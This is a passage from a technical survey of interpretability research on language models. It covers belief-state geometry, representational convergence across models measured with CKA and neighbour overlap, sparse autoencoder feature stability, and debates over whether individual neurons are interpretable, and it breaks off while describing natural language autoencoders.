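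### Building the belief state with attention

The Bayesian rule is recursive, since each belief state depends on the one before. Attention instead handles all earlier tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived an approximation that attention can compute. For position d in a text with tokens z_1 to z_d, it is

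r = π + Σ_s (π T^(|z_s) T^(d−s) − π)

π is the long-run distribution over the hidden states, and each term in the sum is the correction that one token would justify on its own. T^(|z_s) updates on that token, and T^(d−s) lets the correction fade over the steps since then.

In Mess3, the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other two states. At x = 0.15, 55% of it remains after one step and 30% after two. Attention weights in trained one-layer transformers decayed at the same rate. After attention, the activations formed the fractal given by the formula, which differs from the fractal of true belief states. The feed-forward block then transformed the activations so that they formed the fractal of true belief states.

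Piotrowski and colleagues saw the decay before deriving the full attention pattern, so that match was partly explained after the fact. Values of x above 1/3 provide a better test. The factor is then negative, which a single attention head cannot reproduce because attention weights are never negative. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions, while those with two heads reached the predicted solution.

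### From toy processes towards natural text

A belief state over n hidden states takes n − 1 dimensions, and natural language would need far more than any residual stream has. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) propose in *Transformers learn factored representations* that models avoid this problem by splitting the hidden state into parts. They trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes with three hidden states each. Nothing in the data marked the parts. One joint belief state would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate ones take only 5 × 2 = 10. The activations settled into about 10 dimensions. The main models had only 120 numbers per token, too few for the joint belief state, but models with 480, which is enough, gave similar results.

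When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, representing each process with a separate belief state lost some predictive information. The transformers still learned the separate belief states first and added dimensions later. If large models also tended to represent hidden states separately, those states would be easier to find, but the models might leave out real dependencies between them, at least early in training.

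*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea generated 400,000 short documents with Gemma 2 2B, adding one of eight unrelated steering vectors at each token. The vectors were arranged in a ring, and a hidden Markov chain chose among them, keeping the same vector with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on these documents.

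An ideal observer with access to Gemma's probabilities could identify the current state 76% of the time. A linear regression on the new model's activations identified it 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and had an R² of 0.49 for the full belief state. Much of this performance came from recognising the effect of each steering vector on the text. A control model, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, so at most 0.08 of the new model's R² can come from learning the ring.

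Jerpelea also tested whether the eight states themselves lie on a ring, separately from how the model encodes uncertainty about them. The average activations for the states did form a ring, but they would also do so if the model merely retained traces of the previous state. Jerpelea therefore repeated the test using only tokens before the first change of state. With the states in the correct order, the best-fitting circle explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than with any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The mean over all orders is necessarily 2/7, or 29%, so the ring is detectable but faint. The co-occurrence theory might also explain it, since neighbouring states influence nearby words.

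The evidence is still preliminary for large models trained on real text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents among the features of pretrained models. Only one group of features passed tests of both prediction and intervention. Such shapes are weak evidence on their own, because they can also arise when several features cover different parts of one variable.

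### World and task in a grid walker

A process's hidden state can also be a position in space. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports experiments with a walker that starts at the centre of a square grid, moves left, right, up or down, and must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. The model sees up to eight moves and predicts the next one. The walker's position (x, y) and the number of steps taken, t, contain everything needed to predict the rest of the walk.

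For example, a walker that must return to the centre and has moved right, right and up is at (2, 1) with 17 steps left. Counting the possible routes back gives probabilities for the next step of 31% for left, 28% for down, 22% for up and 19% for right. Two other versions of the task used the same grid, one with two possible endpoints and the other with obstacles.

The transformers reached the best possible loss, and they computed their predictions in two stages. The first attention block averaged over the moves so far with nearly equal weights. Each move contributed a vector pointing in its own compass direction, so the average encoded x/t and y/t, here 2/3 and 1/3. A separate contribution from each position encoded the time t, roughly as log t. These three numbers explained 86 to 99% of the variance in the activations after attention. The feed-forward block and later layers then turned them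 into next-move probabilities.

Only the later stage, the feed-forward block, depended strongly on the task. The researchers compared models using linear CKA, a measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, where 1 is a perfect match. Most pairs of models trained on different versions of the task scored 0.95 to 0.97 after attention. A model trained on the basic version and a one-layer model trained on the obstacle version scored 0.82 after attention and 0.43 after the feed-forward block.

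The transformers also represented some positions differently even when they had the same next-move probabilities. In the obstacle version, a walker at (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0) can only go up or down, with the same odds at each place, but the later parts of the walk differ. The activations after attention reflected the walker's position.

The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. Nearly all matched the transformers' loss, and linear probes could recover the position and time from them. But these quantities explained only 48 to 79% of the variance in the hidden vectors, which mixed them with other information. The researchers attribute the difference to architecture. Attention can compute the average displacement in a single step, before any task-specific processing. A recurrent network updates one vector after each move and has to use it both as memory and to make its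 next prediction. Networks with the same loss can therefore have different internal geometries, and a theory of the data alone will not predict which one a network learns.

### Scale and prediction-aligned geometry

Size may matter as well as architecture. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Weilun Xu, May 2026) tested whether distances between activations align more with the subspace that the unembedding matrix reads than with random subspaces of the same size. They did in all seven Pythia models and in three models from other families. But during training, models with at most 1,024 numbers per token (up to 410 million parameters) gradually lost this alignment in their late layers, even as their loss kept falling, while those with at least 2,048 (one billion parameters or more) kept it. In the small models, a few dominant directions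 had moved away from what the unembedding reads, and removing them restored the alignment.

This result needs caution because it relies on distances. In November 2026 Xu rewrote the paper as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and the new abstract no longer mentions the scale finding. In ten models, Xu changed the final activation along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the output scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much, because these directions help distinguish the few most likely next words, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Two activations can therefore be close together and still lead to different predictions, so a measure of overall distance may miss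 differences that affect the output.

### Good prediction without the underlying law

The debate about whether sequence models learn "world models" began largely with OthelloGPT, a network trained on Othello moves. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that its activations represented the state of the board, and that editing this representation changed the moves the model predicted. Similar results followed for chess.

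In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use such a representation when they learn something new. They gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few examples, and checked whether its answers for other move sequences depended on the board. A model that relied on the board would give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and usually different answers for sequences that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not helped.

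The pretrained models tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, the board it produced was often wrong but had the right set of legal moves. Boards that share legal moves lead to different games later, so an optimal recurrent predictor would have to distinguish them. The recurrent networks in the study also treated them alike. Either these networks did not predict optimally, or they held the distinction in a form that fine-tuning did not pick up.

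In the paper's best-known experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict orbits in simulated solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

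This test requires more information than predicting orbits does. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass barely affects its path, so training on positions does little to make a model encode it. This explains only part of the failure, because several of the fitted formulas also leave out the distance.

The failure also depends on the set-up. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so before training the transformer had no information about which bins were neighbours. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers can learn a Newtonian model, based on local forces, if the design makes the representation of space smooth and stable and limits the context to a short stretch of the orbit. With a long context, they instead learn a Keplerian model, based on the geometry of the whole orbit.

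## Do separately trained models arrive at the same representations?

Separately trained language models largely agree on which texts resemble one another, but each model encodes them in its own coordinates. Language models agree much less with vision models, and researchers dispute whether this agreement grows as models improve.

Researchers usually find representations in one model at a time. If separately trained models converge on the same representations, researchers could use a pattern found in a small public model to predict what a larger or closed model contains. Otherwise, they have to repeat the work for every model. Models can perform equally well with different representations, since recurrent networks and transformers learned the same grid walks with different internal geometries.

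### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different datasets and different kinds of data, such as text or images, are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and in the analogy text and images are the shadows.

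"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect separately trained models to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. Larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which rules out many complex ones.

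For an idealised case, they derive what the networks converge to. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best vectors f(a) and f(b) for two observations then satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which the co-occurrence matrix behind the circle of months also approximates. If every event produced exactly one image and one caption, and no two events shared an image or a caption, these probabilities would be the same for images and captions, and both networks would learn the same dot products. Real captions omit much of what an image shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that missing information limits how closely the two networks can agree.

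They tested the hypothesis by comparing neighbours. Let N_A(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in model A. The neighbour overlap of models A and B is the average over all inputs of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. However, the overlap reached only 0.16, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and a perfect match is 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

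### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement of inputs instead of only the nearest ones. Let X and Y hold the activations of two models, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if someone rotates one model's activations or multiplies them all by a constant, and the two models can have vectors of different lengths.

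If each model represents an input with a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose one model gives three inputs the values −1, 0 and 1, while another gives them −1, −1 and 2. CKA is then 3² / (2 × 6) = 0.75, although the second model does not distinguish the first two inputs. In larger models too, the few directions with the most variation dominate the score, so two models can have a high CKA and still differ in detail.

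Unrelated models can also score well above zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score after someone randomly re-pairs the inputs of two models:

average chance CKA = √(r_A r_B) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs and r is the effective number of dimensions over which a model's activations spread. With n = 201 and r = 100 for both models, the chance score is 0.5. Larger models often have wider vectors, so their scores can rise without an increase in similarity. Many studies also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

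### Does agreement grow with capability?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both width and depth. They repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions and recorded the best score over all layers each time. With τ as the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, they rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

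Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on local neighbourhoods rather than one global geometry.

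The correction may be partly responsible for the loss of the global trend. Shi and colleagues point out that the layer with the highest chance score largely sets the threshold, even if the real match is in another layer. Calibration changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 among LLaMA-1 models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 among Pythia models. When they compared fixed layers instead, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of four model families.

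The trends also depend on a seemingly minor choice in how to prepare the activations. For the BLOOMZ family, with Huh and colleagues' preparation, the rank correlation with model size was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With plain normalisation to unit length, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. Because their sign depends on this choice, the BLOOMZ trends are weak evidence for or against convergence.

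The local agreement between images and text is also coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between the vision and language models' nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. In a large set, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap remained stable when k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, grew in proportion to the dataset, so the two kinds of model share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

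Language models agree with one another much more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six of them descriptions of photographs and compared the models' distances between descriptions in the same category, such as one breed of dog. The rank correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues compared Pythia models of the same size trained from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). Neighbour overlap between these models hardly changed as the dataset grew from 256 to 16,384 inputs. Both results suggest that one language model's geometry can be predicted from another's, at least for descriptions of everyday scenes.

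### Why language models might align

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, derive the similarity from a hidden hierarchy in text. They generated two artificial languages in which one hidden symbol expands into two, each of these into two more, and so on down to 16 tokens. The languages shared the rules for the upper levels but had different rules and symbols lower down, just as an English sentence and its Polish translation express the same content in different words.

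The best possible predictor for such text is an algorithm called belief propagation. It works up from the tokens, calculating probabilities for the hidden symbols at each level, and then back down to the next token. This is the tree equivalent of updating a belief state. Doshi and colleagues assume that each layer of a network encodes one step of this algorithm, along with earlier results it still needs. Under this assumption, the early and late layers are specific to one language, while the middle layers contain the shared symbols. Similarity should peak in the middle layers but remain imperfect, because they also retain language-specific information.

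Transformers trained on the artificial languages showed this pattern, even when each transformer learned only one language. Similarity increased with the number of shared levels and with the amount of training data.

Researchers already knew about the peak in the middle layers, but the theory also led to a new prediction. If we subtract from each layer whatever a linear function of the previous layer can predict, the remainder should be the newly computed information, and it should be more similar across languages. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this for most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, using translated sentences from the European Parliament. The result supports the general account but does not show that either model carries out belief propagation.

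Even within one model, the representations of two languages could have similar geometry but different coordinates. A linear probe trained to read a shared hidden symbol from one language worked on the other only if the training data included enough sentences that mixed the two. Halving the share of mixed sentences roughly doubled the amount of data needed. Without any mixed sentences, more data made little difference.

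Some of the similarity in real models may simply reflect shared co-occurrence statistics. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four models clearly grouped concepts related by topic, but only Mistral clearly grouped synonyms that looked different. That pattern fits this explanation better than a common abstract representation of meaning.

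### Is language the endpoint?

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* that other modalities converge towards the structure of language. Their measure starts from one item, finds its nearest neighbours in one model, and then finds the neighbours of those items in the other model. The cycle succeeds if it returns to the starting item. Reversing the order of the models can change the score.

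Across 22 vision models and 29 language models, the cycle succeeded 57.7% of the time when it began with the language model's neighbours and 56.6% when it began with the vision model's. For models of three-dimensional shapes, the rates were 62.8% and 59.8%. Zhang and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as movement towards language.

The data do not show any movement, because they compare finished models, and the asymmetry did not depend on model size. In the paper's synthetic experiments, packing one set of points more tightly than the other was enough to produce the same effect. Language models' activations tend to be tightly packed, which could explain the small gaps without any convergence.

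Other critics question what convergence would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have similar representations, but objects that the "reality" in the Platonic hypothesis is a probability distribution over events, which a representation cannot converge to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity cannot establish what a representation is about. If a model produces the same pattern for dogs and for horses in poor light, finding that pattern in a second model does not show whether it represents dogs. This dispute matters less for prediction, because when models share a mistake, researchers can still use one model to predict it in another.

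### Agreement on the problems that models fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems to 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came in equal numbers from the benchmarks GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations).

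The main results come from 14 of the models, which form 91 pairs. Usama and Chang computed CKA from the activations at the last token of each problem. They classed a problem as hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it, and easy if at least ten did. For a separate group of four base models, which had no instruction tuning, they classed a problem as hard if none solved it and easy if all did.

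| Comparison | CKA on hard problems | CKA on easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| 14 models, all benchmarks | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| Extended to 70 and 72 billion parameters | 0.901 | 0.839 |
| Four base models | 0.962 | 0.827 |
| 14 models, GSM8K only | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The models' representations were more alike on hard problems, which most of the models failed, than on easy ones, except in mathematics. Overall neighbour overlap was also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584). The CKA gap between hard and easy problems was 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions but 0.007 for everyday situations, so only two of the four benchmarks clearly support the finding.

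Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because few methods lead to a correct answer, so successful models have to compute in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and call for an independent test. If they are right, formal logic should show the same reversal.

For the other benchmarks, the proposed explanation involves attention. In six models, attention spread more evenly over the text of harder problems, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. An even average over the text depends less on what a particular model has learned, so it would make different models' representations more alike. This evidence is only correlational.

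Usama and Chang also split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before this decision layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions in similar ways but produce answers differently. However, they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers without explaining how this fits with the low average after the decision layer.

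### Weak points in the comparison

Untrained models had more similar representations than trained ones. Across all 800 problems, average CKA was 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 after training, and neighbour overlap was also higher before training. Usama and Chang infer that models start out similar because of their architecture and that training makes them diverge.

The shared input probably explains much of the high score. Random weights usually spread attention fairly evenly, so the last activation is roughly a random mixture of the words in the problem. Two such mixtures can preserve the same similarities between problems even though neither network has learned anything. So a score of 0.897 on hard problems is not evidence of learned agreement without a score from untrained networks on the same problems to compare it with. The CKA scores are also not calibrated against chance,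 and the chance level may differ between hard and easy problems if their activations spread over different numbers of dimensions.

The evidence that models share information about correctness is weaker still. Usama and Chang trained a linear probe to predict whether one model's answers were correct, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for shuffled labels. But always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, only about three percentage points less than the probe. The two models' vectors also have different numbers of dimensions, and the paper does not explain how a probe trained on one could be applied to the other.

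In the removal experiment, Usama and Chang deleted the subspace that best predicted correctness and counted how many answers changed. Only five problems had been solved by all 14 models, and 1.5% of the answers to those changed, or about one of 70 answers if the test covered every model. They then tested eight models on the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, using only the ones each model had answered correctly, and 5.5% of the answers changed.

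The paper concludes that models share information about correctness but barely use it. The experiment cannot establish this, because it included no comparison with deleting a random subspace of the same size. Deleting single attention heads changed up to 63% of answers in one model, but deleting a head disrupts much more than information about correctness.

### What carries over

Even two models that compute exactly the same outputs can have different activations. If a model's output is Wh, where h is the activation and W is a matrix, then for any invertible matrix V

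Wh = (WV⁻¹)(Vh)

A second model could hold Vh instead of h, where V is an invertible matrix, and get the same result by applying WV⁻¹ where the first model applies W. If V is a rotation, only the coordinates change, as in the residual stream, but a V that stretches some directions more than others can also change distances and CKA.

The training procedure can determine which of these versions a network learns. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of small linear networks to compress and reconstruct data. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs met their criterion for matching CKA at any finite dataset size. With the penalty, pairs matched reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. More data from the same source therefore won't always lead two models to the same representations.

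The relations between inputs are the part of a language model's representations most likely to transfer to another model. If the months form a circle in one model, it is reasonable to predict a circle in another and then check for it. The circle's plane does not carry over, and neither does a probe or steering vector defined in one model's coordinates. To transfer these, researchers first have to fit a map between the two models on shared inputs, as in model stitching, where a learned layer connects the early part of one network to the later part of another. Sparse autoencoders add a complication because their features can differ between training runs even on the same model.

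Similar geometry is also not enough to predict how another model will reach an answer. The best evidence that models agree is about how they arrange descriptions, while the evidence about their later computation is inconsistent. A mechanism found in one model therefore needs to be tested again, by intervention, in any other model.

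## Can activations be read without knowing what to look for?

Researchers can read part of what an activation encodes without choosing a concept beforehand, either as a list of features or as a description in English. No method finds everything an activation encodes, and two runs of the same method can produce different lists. The descriptions are easier to read than the lists, but they contain invented details.

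Linear probes and interchange interventions test only for representations that a researcher has already thought of. For example, a researcher would train a probe for the user's native language only if they suspected that the model represents it. Discovering unexpected representations requires a method that starts from the activations.

### More concepts than dimensions

One option is to find the directions along which activations vary most and work out what each one encodes. For a vector of d numbers, this gives at most d directions, all at right angles to one another, but a model may represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Sharkey and colleagues describe, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as each feature is rarely active.

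Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Give them directions 120 degrees apart:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, the activation is u₁ and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the first feature. If the first two features are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same step leaves the right two features at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and the information is lost. In thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly at right angles to each other, so any two interfere much less.

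### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from activations alone. It computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation, and z holds the strength of each feature in the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than h. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a sum of the few active directions plus a constant. Training minimises

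L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by α, penalises activity in z, for example by adding up the strengths (an L1 penalty). A variant called TopK keeps only the k largest strengths instead. After training, a person or another language model names each feature based on the passages that activate it most.

An autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations leaves out a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Much of the reconstruction error is systematic, since a linear function of the original activation can predict it.

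The penalty on activity can also distort the features. Suppose one feature represents words that begin with L and another represents the word "lion". Activating both incurs a larger penalty than activating one, so the autoencoder may learn an L feature that doesn't activate on "lion". The features also depend on the training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

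### The same data, different features

If a dictionary listed the concepts a model really uses, training a second autoencoder should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a feed-forward block of Pythia 160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

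Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in one of them appeared in none of the others. Overlap fell as the number of features per autoencoder grew, rose with longer training, and was higher with an L1 penalty than with TopK.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss an interpretable feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

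In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 to see which features fail to recur across training runs. For each feature in one autoencoder, they estimated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar feature. This share averaged about 0.75. Most features recurred in nearly every run, but a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features mattered much less to the model. Deleting unstable features barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, while deleting a quarter as many stable ones did clear damage. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of unstable features, compared with 11% of stable ones.

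Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the runs often find the same region of activation space and divide it differently. For example, the circle of months lies in the same plane every time, but many sets of directions describe that plane about equally well. The evidence for this in GPT-2 is suggestive. The unstable features spread over an effective number of dimensions equal to about 60% of the whole space, and regions that large overlap considerably by chance. However, a classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features by their direction did almost as well on another run, which chance overlap would not explain.

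Researchers can estimate from a single training run whether a feature is likely to survive retraining. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six measurements from one run to predict which features would return in other runs, with an AUROC of 0.869 for autoencoders with 64 active features per token. About 64% of the features in those autoencoders were stable, compared with almost none in autoencoders with 256 active features per token.

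### Are single neurons legible after all?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that feed-forward blocks can be interpreted without a learned dictionary because their neurons are already interpretable. A neuron is one of the learned patterns in such a block, together with its output vector. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons, unlike rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, changes what the model computes. This gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful.

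Researchers had mostly abandoned neurons because many seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, blamed such cases on flawed architectures and weak tools rather than superposition. Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

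On this account, many apparent mixtures are extensions of a neuron's original function. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata says the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

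Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron based on experiments. Using only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

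Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description such as "legal writing" would rule out most of it. In the harder simulation test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a neuron does when it fires strongly, but are less informative about its weak activations.

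In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two otherwise unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the Gospel of John, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

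To read these output vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers had introduced earlier in 2026. A Jacobian here is a table of how much each number later in the network changes when a number in an earlier activation changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many tokens to get one linear map per layer, which translates an activation into the words it makes the model more disposed to produce. Some tokens contribute very noisy tables, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore group similar activations, compute a map for each group and give the noisy groups little or no weight. Their version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Both versions still use a single linear map per layer, so they can miss information that the model encodes non-linearly.

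In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Used as steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained ones. They also helped to find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

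### What the neuron measurements leave open

All these results depend on which texts the researchers ran through the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is most valuable where a model encounters something new, and proposes testing neurons on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The post reports no failures on such texts, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't refute the results. However, a 2021 study that Shone and Dunlap cite did find that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

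The choice of tokens also affects how selective a neuron looks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that neurons inside experts respond to few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sends them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. Goodfire's model may differ, because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

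The same study tested whether sparsity holds at other model sizes. For 23 open models, it measured the fewest neurons each could keep per token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%. In each of the four model families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
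| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, far above the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that handles every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. These results are consistent with the claim that most neurons serve one function, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested. But they mean that a complete explanation of one token in a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one is easy to interpret.

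A model with legible neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, which has much more to compress, but not among feed-forward neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, Goodfire's results are compatible with the case for sparse autoencoders on the residual stream.

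### Describing an activation in sentences

Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic and applied them to four Claude models. The method uses two further language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

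1. The researchers run a text through the model under study and record its activation h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers insert h where the embedding of one placeholder token would go, and the verbalizer writes a description z.
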